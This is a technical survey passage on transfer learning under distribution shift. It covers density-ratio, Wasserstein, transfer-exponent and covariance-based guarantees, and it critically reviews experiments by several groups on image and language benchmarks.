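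*Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) describes methods that align features and minimise upstream error as "fundamentally flawed" when label frequencies differ. It instead proposes matching the distribution of the features within each label. Wu and colleagues call features whose distributions match in this way conditionally invariant components. In example B, with inputs above 1/2 labelled 1, the input x is not conditionally invariant, because positive inputs move towards 1 downstream. The feature that equals 1 when x is above 1/2 and 0 when x is below it is conditionally invariant and predicts the label perfectly. An alignment method would still penalise this feature, because its overall distribution changes, with W1 = 1/4.

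Conditional invariance also lets the learner estimate the downstream label frequencies without downstream labels. Suppose a classifier on invariant features marks 80% of upstream positives and 10% of upstream negatives as positive. Both rates are the same downstream. If the classifier marks 66% of downstream inputs as positive, the true share p of positives satisfies 0.8p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.66, which gives p = 80%. The learner can then reweight the upstream examples to match that share. Wu and colleagues build an algorithm on this kind of correction and bound its downstream error when both the inputs and the label frequencies shift.

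Their learner finds the invariant features by comparing several labelled upstream domains and penalising differences within each label. This tends to be cautious, since it discards any feature that varies between upstream domains, even one that would have been useful downstream. Alignment with the downstream inputs can keep more features, but it may also pick up what Wu and colleagues call label-flipping features, whose correlation with the label changes sign between stages, like the feature in Zhao and colleagues' example.

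Invariant features can expose such a failure. If an invariant classifier has an error of 10% downstream, and another classifier disagrees with it on 40% of unlabelled downstream inputs, the other classifier must be wrong on at least 30%. Wu and colleagues use invariant components this way to put a lower bound on the downstream error of other methods. They also propose aligning the joint distribution of the learned and invariant features between upstream and downstream data. If a learned feature rises with the invariant one upstream but falls as it rises downstream, the joint distributions differ even if each feature's own distribution matches. They prove that, for data that follow certain linear causal models, this alignment reduces the risk of label flipping.

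All of this assumes that features invariant across the upstream domains stay invariant downstream. Wu and colleagues argue that this is plausible when the upstream domains are varied, and that such features arise naturally when the label causes them, as a disease causes symptoms. Unlabelled inputs are not enough to confirm this assumption. If every upstream hospital photographs tumours next to a ruler, the ruler is a conditionally invariant feature upstream, and a classifier that relies on it will miss tumours at a hospital that doesn't use rulers.

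## Guarantees based on density ratios and covariance instead

A guarantee can also depend on how often each input occurs and ignore how far apart the inputs are. Let w(x) be the density ratio, the downstream density at x divided by the upstream one. Let e(x) be a predictor's excess loss at x, meaning its expected loss there minus the lowest possible. Under covariate shift, e is the same function at both stages, and it is never negative. If w(x) ≤ C for every x, then

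downstream excess risk = E[w(X)·e(X)] ≤ C · E[e(X)] = C · upstream excess risk, with X ~ P.

The predictor can be arbitrarily steep because the proof doesn't require comparing two different inputs. If the upstream excess risk goes to zero with more upstream data, so does the downstream excess risk, even though the shift stays the same.

The comparison has to be with the true function, not just with the best predictor in a limited class. Suppose the label is x, the inputs shift from uniform to density 2x as in example B, and the learner can only output a constant. The best constant upstream is 1/2. Its squared error downstream is 0.083, compared with 0.056 for the best constant there, 2/3, and more upstream data cannot close this gap.

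### Changes in frequency and small movements

In example B the density ratio is 2x, so C = 2. The predictor 0.9x has an upstream excess risk of 0.0033, so the ratio bound on its downstream excess risk is 0.0067. The W1 bound is the same, 0.0033 + 0.02/6. But if the analyst knows only a fixed limit L on the slope of the loss, the ratio bound goes to zero as training reduces the upstream excess risk to zero, while the W1 bound never falls below L/6.

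The ranking reverses in Example A, the translation by δ, because the density ratio is infinite for any δ above zero, while the W1 bound adds only Lδ. In the table, u is the upstream excess risk.

| Upstream and downstream inputs | Largest density ratio | Ratio bound | W1 bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example A with δ = 0.01 | infinite | none | u + 0.01L |
| Example B | 2 | 2u | u + L/6 |
| Example B with the stages swapped | infinite | none | u + L/6 |
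| Half at 0 and half at 1, then all at 0 | 2 | 2u | u + L/2 |
| Uniform on [0,1], rounded up to hundredths | infinite | none | u + 0.005L |

Density ratios therefore suit shifts that change how often inputs occur, as when a clinic sees more elderly patients or a downstream task draws all its inputs from one of several upstream domains. For small changes to the inputs themselves, such as those from a recalibrated sensor or mild image compression, W1 is suitable.

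The largest density ratio also grows quickly with dimension. If ten independent coordinates all shift as in example B, it reaches 2¹⁰ = 1,024, while W1 rises only from 0.17 to between 0.53 and 0.58.

The two bounds can be combined. Let S be any distribution whose density is at most C times the upstream density. Going from P to S costs a factor C, and going from S to Q costs a transport term:

downstream excess risk ≤ C · upstream excess risk + L · W1(S, Q).

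Choosing S = P gives the W1 bound, and S = Q gives the ratio bound. In example A, let S equal Q on [δ, 1] and put the remaining mass δ on [1 − δ, 1], which doubles the density there. Only this mass has to move a distance δ, so the bound is 2u + Lδ². With δ = 0.01, the transport term falls from 0.01L to 0.0001L.

### Importance weighting

If a learner knows the ratio, it can multiply each upstream example's loss by w(x). The weighted average has the same expected value as the downstream loss, so training targets that loss even when the class of predictors is limited. In the example with constants, weighted training finds 2/3 instead of 1/2.

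Weighting can increase variance. For losses between 0 and 1, the variance of a weighted average over n examples is at most E[w(X)²]/n, with X ~ P. Without a shift, the corresponding bound is 1/n, so n weighted examples are roughly equivalent to n/E[w²] ordinary ones. In example B, E[w²] is 4/3, so a million weighted examples are equivalent to about 750,000 ordinary ones. With ten such coordinates, E[w²] is (4/3)¹⁰ ≈ 18, and the equivalent number falls to about 56,000.

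Rare examples with huge weights can dominate the average. If upstream inputs follow a standard normal distribution and the downstream mean is shifted by 3, E[w²] = e⁹ ≈ 8,100. If the mean stays the same but the variance doubles, E[w²] is infinite. In *Marginal Singularity, and the Benefits of Labels in Covariate-Shift*, Kpotufe and Martinet (2018) cite earlier work showing that well-separated normal distributions are hard for importance weighting, and suggest they may be hard for any method.

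In practice the learner must also estimate w. Kpotufe and Martinet point out that the error in this estimate usually dominates the bounds, and can be far larger than the learning problem itself requires.

Kernel ridge regression fits a smooth function while penalising its norm. *Optimally tackling covariate shift in RKHS-based nonparametric regression* (Ma, Pathak and Wainwright, 2022) proves guarantees for this method when the density ratio is bounded and, with weighting, when the ratio's second moment is bounded. Columbia University's *Lecture 3* describes a result by Wang (2023) that allows unbounded ratios by using pseudo-labels, labels that a model trained upstream assigns to unlabelled downstream inputs.

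### The transfer exponent

To predict the label at x, a learner with a smooth target function mainly needs upstream examples near x. Kpotufe and Martinet therefore compare the probabilities of balls instead of densities. Let B(x, r) be the ball of radius r around x. The transfer exponent is the smallest γ for which some constant K > 0 satisfies

P(B(x, r)) ≥ K · r^γ · Q(B(x, r))

for every downstream input x and every radius r up to the diameter of the space.

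A bounded density ratio gives an exponent γ of 0. If upstream inputs have density proportional to |x|^γ on [−1, 1] and downstream inputs are uniform there, the ratio is infinite at 0 but the exponent is γ. The exponent can be finite even when no density ratio exists. If upstream inputs are uniform in a unit cube and downstream inputs are uniform on the cross-section through its centre parallel to one face, the exponent is 1, the difference in dimension. W1 is 1/4 here, so a W1 bound would keep a term of L/4 however much upstream data there was. If the upstream and downstream distributions are swapped, γ is infinite.

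Their theorem concerns classification with two labels. The probability of a positive label has smoothness β, which is at most 1 here. At most a constant times t^a of the downstream inputs have a probability within t of 1/2 without being exactly 1/2, so a larger a means fewer ambiguous inputs. If the downstream inputs are spread fairly evenly over d dimensions, the best achievable excess error is of order

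(n^(D/(D+γ/β)) + m)^(−(1+a)/D), where D = 2 + d/β.

A nearest-neighbour classifier trained on both samples achieves this rate. For aβ ≤ d, no classifier can improve on it by more than a constant factor, even one that knows both input distributions exactly. Unlabelled data therefore cannot improve the rate.

The formula converts upstream examples into an equivalent number of downstream examples. With β = a = 1 and d = 2, the error is of order (n^(4/(4+γ)) + m)^(−1/2). Ignoring constants, a million upstream examples are equivalent to a million downstream ones for γ = 0, about 63,000 for γ = 1 and 1,000 for γ = 4. In example A, γ is infinite and upstream data do not improve the rate. For such cases, Kpotufe and Martinet add a term to the bound that accounts for downstream inputs outside the upstream support.

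They also give a procedure for choosing which downstream inputs to label when γ is unknown. It selects an input only if too few of that input's nearest neighbours are already in the labelled set, and it repeats this check for several neighbourhood sizes. When the upstream data already cover the downstream inputs well enough, it is unlikely to select any.

### An average instead of a worst case

The transfer exponent depends on the downstream input with the worst coverage, even if such inputs are rare. Pathak, Ma and Wainwright (2022), in *A new similarity measure for covariate shift with applications to nonparametric regression*, average over the downstream inputs instead:

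ρ_h(P, Q) = E[1/P(B(X, h))], with X ~ Q.

This quantity appears in the error of a simple estimator that predicts at x by averaging the labels of all examples within distance h. If the true function has smoothness β ≤ 1, averaging over the ball causes a squared bias of order h^(2β). About n·P(B(x, h)) upstream examples fall into the ball, so the variance is of order 1/(n·P(B(x, h))). Averaging over downstream inputs gives

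mean squared error ≤ constant · (h^(2β) + ρ_h(P, Q)/n).

A smaller h reduces the bias but leaves fewer examples to average. If ρ_h grows no faster than h^(−α) as h shrinks, the best choice of h gives an error of order n^(−2β/(2β+α)). With m downstream examples as well, inputs in [0,1] and α ≥ 1, the error is of order

(n^((2β+1)/(2β+α)) + m)^(−2β/(2β+1)).

Pathak and colleagues prove that no estimator has a better rate over all pairs of distributions with the same α. In their hardest cases for α > 1, the downstream inputs lie in the middle of many small intervals, where upstream inputs are rare.

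Swapping the stages of example B shows the advantage of the average over the transfer exponent. Upstream inputs now have density 2x and downstream inputs are uniform, so the density ratio 1/(2x) is unbounded near 0 and importance weights have infinite variance. The transfer exponent is 1, which gives an error of n^(−1/2) for Lipschitz functions. The average gives n^(−2/3), apart from a logarithmic factor, because very few downstream inputs lie close to 0. For a million samples, these rates are 0.001 and 0.0001.

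When the density ratio is bounded by C, the same theory improves on the basic inequality. The effective number of upstream examples falls from n to n/C, which multiplies the error by C^(2β/(2β+d)) rather than C. For β = d = 1 and C = 8, the factor is 4 instead of 8.

### Unbounded inputs and combined samples

Both measures based on balls become infinite when inputs are unbounded. Zamolodtchikov (2026), in *A Minimax Theory of Nonparametric Regression Under Covariate Shift*, uses the upstream density p itself and asks for which exponents s the average

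E[p(X)^(−s)], with X ~ Q,

is finite. Let s_P be the supremum of these exponents. It is small when many downstream inputs fall where upstream inputs are rare. With upstream data alone, the squared error is of order n^(−min(s_P, b)) up to logarithms, where b = 2β/(2β+d) is the usual exponent without a shift.

Suppose the inputs follow exponential distributions, with mean 1 upstream and mean μ downstream. Then s_P = 1/μ. For Lipschitz functions of one input, b is 2/3, so a downstream mean below 1.5 does not slow the rate, even though the density ratio is unbounded for every μ above 1. For μ = 3, the rate drops to n^(−1/3).

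Most earlier rates for combined samples were no better than the rate for the more useful sample alone, but Zamolodtchikov shows that a combination can do better. For μ = 3, with n upstream and m downstream examples and m between n^(1/3) and n, the error is of order n^(−1/6)·m^(−1/2). With a million upstream and a thousand downstream examples, the rate is about 0.01 for either sample alone and about 0.003 for both together. The upstream data are dense near zero and the downstream data reach further into the tail, so an estimator that adapts to the local density can use each sample where it is stronger.

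The estimator averages the labels of the k nearest neighbours, with a different k at each input. Using it requires knowing b but not s_P. The theorem assumes that the probability of every ball of radius up to 1 is roughly its volume times the density at its centre. Exponential and heavier-tailed distributions can satisfy this condition, but normal distributions do not. In example A, p is zero on the new strip, so s_P is zero and the theorem gives no rate.

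### Smooth labels outside the upstream support

A classifier only has to decide whether the label probability is above or below 1/2, so smoothness can determine the best label at an input that never occurs upstream. *Harnessing the Power of Vicinity-Informed Analysis for Classification under Covariate Shift* (Fujikawa, Akimoto and colleagues, 2024) uses this to modify the measure of Pathak and colleagues. For each downstream input x, the modified measure replaces 1/P(B(x, r)) with the smallest value of 1/P(B(x′, r)) over inputs x′ close enough to x that smoothness guarantees the same best label.

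In their example, upstream inputs are uniform on [−7/8, 7/8], downstream inputs are uniform on [−1, 1], and a positive label has probability (1 + x)/2. The density ratio and the transfer exponent are infinite. But every input within 1/2 of x = 1 has the same best label as x = 1, and some of those inputs occur upstream. A nearest-neighbour classifier trained without any downstream examples then has excess error of order at most n^(−1/2), up to a logarithmic factor.

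The same argument works for example A if the probability of a positive label is 1/4 + x/2 and δ is below 1/2. The decision boundary is at x = 1/2, well inside the upstream range. If the boundary were inside the new strip, inputs just beyond the boundary would have neighbourhoods too small to reach any upstream input, and the guarantee would fail.

Because this result concerns classification error, it avoids the Lδ term that remains in the W1 bound. In regression, the function's values on the strip remain partly uncertain even with unlimited upstream data.

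### Covariance dominance for linear representations

For linear functions, neither densities nor distances are needed. If the learned and true functions differ by v·x, the squared error is vᵀΣv, where Σ is the average of xxᵀ over the inputs. Du and colleagues assume that inputs have mean zero and that

Σ_t ⪰ c · Σ_Q

for every upstream task t, meaning that the upstream variance in each direction is at least c times the downstream variance. It follows that the downstream error is at most 1/c times the upstream error. The condition only has to hold for a constant fraction of the tasks.

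This condition is much weaker than requiring a bounded density ratio. Upstream inputs of −1 or 1 and downstream inputs of −2 or 2 share no values, but c is 1/4. The calculation also works for averages of x² when the mean is not zero. In example A with δ = 0.01, that average rises from 0.333 to 0.343, so the squared error of a function proportional to x grows by 3%, although the density ratio is infinite. In example B, the squared error grows by 50%.

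With r features, d input coordinates and diverse upstream tasks, Du and colleagues bound the downstream excess risk, averaged over random new heads, by a constant times

σ² · (r·d/(c·n) + r/m),

up to logarithms, where σ² is the variance of the label noise. For r = 5, d = 1,000, c = 0.1, a million upstream samples and 500 downstream ones, the terms in brackets are 0.05 and 0.01. Ordinary regression on the downstream data alone would give d/m = 2. The theorem needs more samples from each upstream task than there are input coordinates. It also needs c to be known only for the purpose of the bound, since the algorithm does not use it.

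### A coverage constant for nonlinear representations

Zhang and colleagues extend this idea to nonlinear representations. They relate the upstream and downstream values of the earlier matrix Λ, the average of eeᵀ, where e is the residual of the best linear prediction of h*(x) from h′(x). The coverage constant μ_X is the smallest number for which

Λ_Q ⪯ μ_X · Λ_t

holds for every upstream task t and every representation in the class. A second constant, μ_F, measures how well the upstream heads cover the downstream head. If the downstream head lies in the span of the upstream ones, the task diversity ν of Tripuraneni and colleagues is at least 1/(μ_X·μ_F). This separates the effect of the inputs from that of the heads.

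For T upstream tasks with n samples in total, the downstream excess risk is at most of order

σ² · ( r/m + μ_X·μ_F · (r·T + C(H))/n ),

where C(H) is the complexity of the representation class. As with the density ratio, the shift multiplies an error that disappears with more data. The number of samples needed per task is of order r + C(H)/T, so it no longer has to exceed the number of input coordinates when there are many tasks. The theorem also covers samples that depend on each other, such as successive states of a robot, if that dependence fades quickly enough.

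If the upstream and downstream tasks have the same input distribution, μ_X = 1. If the density ratio of the downstream inputs to each upstream task's inputs is at most C, then μ_X is at most C. This is because the squared error of the best upstream linear prediction grows by at most a factor of C when it is used downstream, and the best downstream linear prediction does at least as well. In example B, μ_X is therefore at most 2 for any class of networks.

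Zhang and colleagues remark that if the upstream and downstream inputs have disjoint supports, the upstream error is generally uninformative about the downstream error, even when all tasks share the same head. For example, with upstream inputs on [0,1] and downstream inputs on [1,2], the functions x and min(x, 1) give a Λ_P of zero but a nonzero Λ_Q. The problem can also arise when the supports overlap, as in example A, where the same pair makes μ_X infinite for every positive δ. The theorem therefore does not require identical inputs, but a flexible class of networks still needs upstream data wherever downstream inputs occur.

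Computing μ_X would require a search over the whole class. Zhang and colleagues instead directly estimate the diversity of a single trained representation. They fit the best linear head for each task, then divide the average upstream error by the downstream error. Without label noise, the estimate converges to the true ratio as the number of samples grows, but noise biases it. The estimate also requires downstream labels, so it can be used to diagnose a poor match but not to predict one from inputs alone.

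### Representations learned by reconstruction

The ratio bound also applies to pretraining without labels if the loss is an average of non-negative per-input losses. An autoencoder, for example, learns a representation h and a decoder g that reconstructs the input from the features. If the mean squared reconstruction error is u upstream and the density ratio is at most C, the error downstream is at most C·u.

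This gives a guarantee for any label that is a Lipschitz function f of the input, with constant G. The head f(g(z)) decodes the features z and applies f to the result. Its squared error is at most G²·C·u, which is 0.018 for G = 3, C = 2 and u = 0.001. The guarantee requires no upstream labels or diverse tasks. But this head is usually nonlinear, so finding it may take many downstream labels, and a linear head may do much worse.

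The alignment loss of Jiao, Ma and colleagues has this form, so it grows by at most a factor C. Their other term, the W1 distance between the features and a reference distribution, does not have this form and can grow by more than a factor C. If the feature is x itself and the reference is uniform on [0,1], that distance rises from 0 to 1/6 in example B, where C is 2.

### When finetuning helps in linear regression

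*The Power and Limitation of Pretraining-Finetuning for Linear Regression under Covariate Shift* (Wu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) studies a method that adjusts all weights downstream instead of freezing a representation. Stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights after each example, passes once through the upstream data and then once through the downstream data. The true weights are the same at both stages, and only the inputs differ.

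They first ask how many upstream examples can replace m downstream ones. If the covariance matrices share their eigenvectors and the signal is not much stronger than the noise, a number of order

κ · m²/D

is enough, up to logarithms. D is the effective number of directions in which m downstream examples provide useful information. κ is the largest ratio of downstream to upstream variance among the leading downstream directions. For κ = 1, D = 100 and m = 1,000, about 10,000 upstream examples suffice. Since D is at least of order 1, about m² examples are always enough when κ is bounded. Unlike covariance dominance, this condition ignores directions with so little downstream variance that m downstream examples could not reveal their weights either.

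Finetuning relaxes the condition further, because a few downstream examples can correct the directions with the most downstream variance. Upstream data then only have to cover directions with moderate downstream variance. Wu, Zou and colleagues construct a case in which the most important downstream direction has almost no variance upstream. Another direction matters less downstream but is easy to learn upstream, and many more directions contribute only noise. Ignoring constants and logarithms, pretraining alone needs about 10⁸ upstream examples to reach an excess risk of 0.0001, and downstream training alone needs about a million downstream examples. Pretraining followed by finetuning needs only about 10,000 of each. Finetuning only has to learn the most important direction, so it can use small steps, which keep out the noise from the others.

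They also simulated regression with 200 inputs. The variances fell steadily from one direction to the next both upstream and downstream, except that the order of the k largest upstream variances was reversed. The direction with the most downstream variance had k² times as much variance downstream as upstream, a ratio of 25 for k = 5, 100 for k = 10 and 400 for k = 20. For k = 5, pretraining alone matched training on downstream data. For k = 10, pretraining alone did much worse, but finetuning on a few downstream examples removed the difference. For k = 20, finetuning needed nearly as many downstream examples as training from scratch.

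## Evidence from trained models

A direct test of the shift tolerance would measure W1 between the upstream and downstream inputs for many pairs of datasets and check whether transfer gets worse as W1 grows. Jiao and colleagues tried their method on four image collections and one regression problem, but neither the paper nor its supplement gives W1 between any two domains. Their results therefore show how well the training method works but not how much shift it tolerates.

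### Held-out image domains

OfficeHome, like PACS, varies the style of the pictures, and has 65 classes of everyday objects. VLCS combines four photo collections, and TerraIncognita contains wildlife photographs from cameras at four locations. Jiao and colleagues hold out one domain at a time. They train on 80% of the images in the other three domains, then on 80% of the held-out domain, and test on its remaining 20%. On average, the upstream stage has only three times as many images as the downstream stage, whereas the theory assumes a much larger ratio.

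The representation is a ResNet-50 followed by one more layer. EfficientNet, a second image network, is used as q, the function that adds what the upstream features lack. Both networks are pretrained on ImageNet, so the upstream domains are not the only source of transferred knowledge.

The table gives accuracy in per cent. Plain training minimises the average upstream loss, and DRO minimises the loss on the worst upstream domain.

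| Dataset | Plain training | DRO | Jiao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 94.1 | 94.4 | 95.7 |
| VLCS | 82.0 | 82.2 | 85.3 |
| OfficeHome | 79.9 | 80.9 | 84.0 |
| TerraIncognita | 87.1 | 87.5 | 84.2 |
| Average, as printed | 85.9 | 85.7 | 87.3 |
| Average, recomputed | 85.8 | 86.3 | 87.3 |

In the printed averages, plain training comes closest to the new method, 1.4 points behind. But averages calculated from the table's individual rows put DRO ahead of plain training and only about one point behind the new method. The new method scores highest on three datasets, but on TerraIncognita it scores about three points below both DRO and plain training.

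Jiao and colleagues also compared their method with a nearest-neighbour classifier by Cai and Wei, which has guarantees of the kind density-ratio theory provides. On the dog and elephant images in PACS, Jiao and colleagues' method averaged 96% and the nearest-neighbour classifier 59%. The classifier's rule for choosing the number of neighbours never stopped on such high-dimensional inputs, so Jiao and colleagues tried fixed numbers from 3 to 10 and reported the best result.

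The regression task is to predict the wear of a cutting tool from the forces on it. Each of the three domains, C1, C4 and C6, serves once as the downstream task. Plain training followed by a linear head had mean absolute errors of 8.68, 5.54 and 2.14. The full method reduced them to 1.22, 1.47 and 1.23.

### Where the improvement came from

Jiao and colleagues removed parts of the method to find out which ones matter. The averages below cover all sixteen held-out image domains.

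| Upstream training | Downstream model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Linear head | 84.8 |
| New method | Linear head | 84.5 |
| None | EfficientNet alone | 80.7 |
| New method | Linear head and EfficientNet, no independence penalty | 84.3 |
| New method | Linear head and EfficientNet, with independence penalty | 87.3 |

The new upstream training, which includes the W1 penalty on the features, did no better on average than plain training. It gained about one point on PACS and VLCS but lost three on TerraIncognita. The improvement appeared only when the downstream model combined EfficientNet with a penalty that keeps its output independent of the upstream features. The comparison does not test this combination with plain upstream training, so the new upstream training may not have contributed to the improvement.

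Jiao and colleagues chose the weight of the W1 penalty from two values, 0 and 10, by accuracy on upstream validation images, so the penalty may have been inactive in some runs. The reported spreads also understate the uncertainty of the ablation, because Jiao and colleagues repeated only the downstream training and reused a single upstream run.

A separate experiment on OfficeHome varied the number of features, using 15% of the usual downstream training images and a nonlinear head. Average accuracy was 63% with 256 features, 68% with 1,024 and 50% with 8,192. The drop at 8,192 agrees with the version of the theorem for nonlinear heads, in which more features slow downstream learning.

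### Success far outside the tolerance

A rough calculation suggests that these experiments violate the theorem's condition on the inputs. With about 6,000 upstream images from PACS, the tolerance n^(−1/2) is about 0.013, ignoring constants. Sketches are mostly white paper. If they are 0.3 brighter on average than the other styles, on a scale from 0 to 1, the means of the two input distributions are at least 0.3 × √150,528 ≈ 116 apart for images of 224 by 224 pixels. W1 is at least as large, so it is nearly 9,000 times the tolerance. The full method still classified 92.6% of the sketches correctly.

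That accuracy does not prove that much knowledge transferred from the upstream domains, because EfficientNet reached 90.8% on sketches without any upstream domain. A linear head on frozen features from the new upstream training reached only 89.6%. Features of the same kind beat EfficientNet alone by 4.7 points on art and 6.0 points on cartoons. Upstream images therefore seem to have helped least with sketches, the style that looks most unlike the others. But the networks being compared also differ, so the shift may not be the only reason.

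### A Wasserstein bound next to the measured loss

Mehra and colleagues computed a bound with a Wasserstein term and compared it with the loss of trained classifiers. Their bound relates the target task to a reference task, such as ImageNet classification, that uses the same frozen encoder. The reference task need not be the one on which the encoder was trained, which is useful when the pretraining data are secret. The bound is

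target loss ≤ reweighted reference loss + label mismatch + τ · W.

The reweighting changes how often each reference class occurs. The label mismatch is the uncertainty that remains about the target label once the reference label is known. W is the label-preserving Wasserstein distance between the target features and a linear transformation of the reference features, and τ is an upper bound on the slope of the loss.

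The algorithm alternates between finding the best transport plan and adjusting the linear transformation to reduce the average distance that plan moves the data. In most experiments, Mehra and colleagues paired each reference class with a random target class, which makes the label mismatch zero. The transformation then had to move each reference class onto its paired target class.

The table shows results for images of digits. MNIST and USPS contain greyscale handwritten digits, MNIST-M has coloured backgrounds, and SVHN contains photographs of house numbers. CLIP is an encoder pretrained on images with captions.

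| Encoder | Reference | Target | Bound | Measured loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network trained on MNIST | MNIST | USPS | 2.80 | 1.23 |
| CLIP | MNIST | USPS | 2.46 | 2.02 |
| CLIP | MNIST | MNIST-M | 2.48 | 2.20 |
| CLIP | SVHN | USPS | 2.66 | 2.02 |
| CLIP | SVHN | MNIST-M | 2.65 | 2.20 |

For CLIP, the bound exceeds the measured loss by 0.28 to 0.64, which is close for a transfer bound. However, a classifier that assigns probability 1/10 to every digit has a cross-entropy of ln 10, or about 2.30. If the losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, all five bounds are higher than that, so they do not guarantee that the encoder helps. The measured losses for CLIP are also close to 2.30, probably because the penalty that limits the slope of the loss keeps the predicted probabilities nearly equal, even when the most likely class is correct.

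Which reference gave the better bound depended on the reference loss as well as the similarity of the inputs. MNIST gave a smaller bound for MNIST-M than SVHN did, even though SVHN and MNIST-M both contain coloured digits, because a linear classifier on CLIP's features is about 98% accurate on MNIST and 61% on SVHN. After Mehra and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on each reference, these accuracies rose to 99% and 95%, and SVHN became the better reference for MNIST-M.

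They also used the bound to choose among five pretrained networks for a new task, with ImageNet as the reference. To save time, they replaced the Wasserstein distance with differences between means and covariances. The correlation between this score and accuracy after fine-tuning the whole network was −0.77 for pet breeds, −0.97 for textures and −0.72 for aircraft. The correlation should be negative because a lower bound should mean higher accuracy. When the algorithm estimated the target labels instead of using the true ones, the correlation for aircraft weakened to −0.16. LEEP, an earlier score based on the pretrained model's own predictions, had an average absolute correlation of 0.90, compared with 0.82 for the new score.

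With five networks, a correlation must exceed 0.88 in absolute value to be significant at the 5% level, and only the correlation for textures does. The experiment tests the distance between features, because the raw images are the same for all five networks and W1 between the inputs therefore cannot explain which network transfers best.

### Choosing upstream classes by distance

Goyal and Edwards used W1 to decide what to train on. Given k upstream classes with feature distributions P₁, …, P_k, they look for weights w₁, …, w_k that sum to 1 and minimise

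W1(w₁P₁ + … + w_kP_k, Q),

where Q is the distribution of the downstream features. Suppose three classes sit at 0, 1 and 5, and half of the downstream features are at 0 and half at 1. Equal weights give W1 = 1.5, while weights of 1/2, 1/2 and 0 give zero. For a downstream task with T-shirts, trousers and pullovers, the method kept dresses, shirts and coats and dropped shoes and bags.

Their main experiment has sixteen downstream tasks, each with three classes that do not occur upstream. They train a small network on the ResNet-50 features of the weighted upstream classes, then refit its last layer on a small number of labelled downstream images, such as 100 per class. Averaging their results over the sixteen tasks gives the following accuracies.

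| Choice of upstream classes | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Weights that minimise W1 | 66.8 |
| All classes | 64.0 |
| Classes with the nearest mean features | 56.8 |
| Random subset | 54.3 |

Every method used the same number of training images, so the advantage does not come from extra data. Minimising W1 gave the best result in 13 of the 16 tasks, although the paper's text reports only two exceptions, not three. In nine further tasks from Office-31, OfficeHome and VisDA, it was best every time and beat using all classes by 3.6 points on average.

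This is the clearest sign here that reducing a Wasserstein distance can improve transfer, since the experimenters chose the upstream data to make the distance small. However, the selection also brings in classes that resemble the new ones, so the labels become more relevant too. On PACS, where the picture style changes as well as the classes, the gain over using all classes was only one point. Goyal and Edwards attribute the losses to errors in the weights, which they have to estimate from a limited sample of 2,048-dimensional features.

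### Distances between labelled datasets

W1 between inputs ignores the labels, but a new task usually changes both. In 2020, Alvarez-Melis and Fusi, in *Geometric Dataset Distances via Optimal Transport*, proposed a distance that covers both, even if the two datasets have no label in common. They represent a label y by P_y, the distribution of the inputs that carry it. In the simplest version, matching an example (x, y) with an example (x′, y′) costs

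‖x − x′‖ + W1(P_y, P_y′),

and the optimal transport dataset distance (OTDD) is the lowest average cost over all transport plans.

Suppose the inputs of two datasets are uniform on [0,1], so W1 between them is zero. The first dataset has one label below 1/2 and another above it. If the second has the same two regions with the labels swapped, OTDD is also zero, which is sensible because a new head can rename the classes. If the second dataset instead alternates labels in very thin stripes, each of its classes is spread over the whole interval. Every class of the first dataset is then about 1/4 from every class of the second, so OTDD is about 1/4.

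OTDD is slow to compute because it requires solving a transport problem for each pair of classes and another for the whole datasets. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Lightspeed Geometric Dataset Distance via Sliced Optimal Transport*, replaced it with a sliced version. They project each input to a number, summarise its class by moments of that class's projected inputs, and combine these values into a single number per example. They then compare these numbers across the two datasets as in the ordinary sliced distance. The running time grows almost linearly with the number of examples and does not depend on the number of classes.

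Three experiments tested how well both distances predict transfer. In two, the outcome is the accuracy lost by adapting an upstream model instead of training fully on the downstream data, so a useful distance should correlate positively with it. In the third, the outcome is accuracy itself, so the correlation should be negative.

| Experiment | Correlation with | OTDD | Sliced version |
|---|---|---|---|
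| MNIST and related images, small convolutional network | Accuracy lost | about 0.40 | 0.40 |
| News, reviews and other text, BERT | Accuracy lost | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Altered Tiny-ImageNet to CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | Accuracy | −0.70 | −0.74 |

The figures for text are Pearson correlations, which measure a linear relation, and the others are rank correlations. A Pearson correlation of 0.48 means the distance accounts for about 23% of the variation in accuracy loss. On text, the sliced version took about a tenth of the time. Two other fast approximations had rank correlations of 0.37 and 0.16 on the MNIST-like images.

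The third experiment comes closest to a controlled input shift. Nguyen and colleagues randomly changed the brightness, contrast, saturation and hue of the upstream images, which left the labels intact, and kept the downstream data the same. The correlation was the strongest of the three experiments, but distance may not be the whole cause. A very dark or washed-out image contains less information, so training on it could reduce accuracy even if the downstream images were equally dark.

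Later work has done more to improve approximations of OTDD than to test whether they predict transfer. *Slicing Wasserstein Over Wasserstein Via Functional Optimal Transport* (2025) introduces another sliced distance, which follows OTDD more closely than Nguyen and colleagues' version across 100 dataset splits. The comparison treats OTDD as the truth and does not use transfer accuracy. A closer match to OTDD cannot be expected to predict transfer much better than OTDD does. *Flowing Datasets with Wasserstein over Wasserstein Gradient Flows* (2025) uses a related distance to gradually move labelled MNIST images towards a small downstream dataset, such as Fashion-MNIST, and adds them to that dataset's training set.

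### Feature overlap and task complexity

*Unified Structural Factors for Transfer Learning Generalization with PAC-Bayesian Guarantees* (Gao, 2026) argues that tasks at similar distances often transfer very differently, and proposes two other predictors of transfer. The feature overlap rate is the average share of a downstream feature vector's squared length that lies in the subspace spanned by the upstream features. The effective task complexity is the entropy of the downstream task's division into hidden subtasks, which is higher when there are many subtasks of similar size.

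For six pairs of language tasks, Gao fine-tuned BERT on one task and applied it to the other without any downstream labels. The task in MNLI and RTE is to decide whether one sentence implies another, in QQP and MRPC whether two sentences mean the same, and in SST-2 whether a review is positive. STS-B requires a similarity score. To estimate the overlap, Gao kept enough of the main directions of the upstream features to explain 95% of their variance. To estimate the complexity, Gao clustered the downstream features. W2 is like W1, but it averages squared distances and then takes the square root.

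| Upstream → downstream | Risk | W2 | KL divergence | Overlap | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QQP → MRPC | 0.209 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| MNLI → RTE | 0.275 | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.68 | 1.04 |
| SST-2 → MRPC | 0.282 | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.70 | 1.05 |
| QQP → RTE | 0.301 | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.66 | 1.18 |
| MNLI → STS-B | 0.336 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.61 | 1.29 |
| SST-2 → STS-B | 0.348 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 1.31 |
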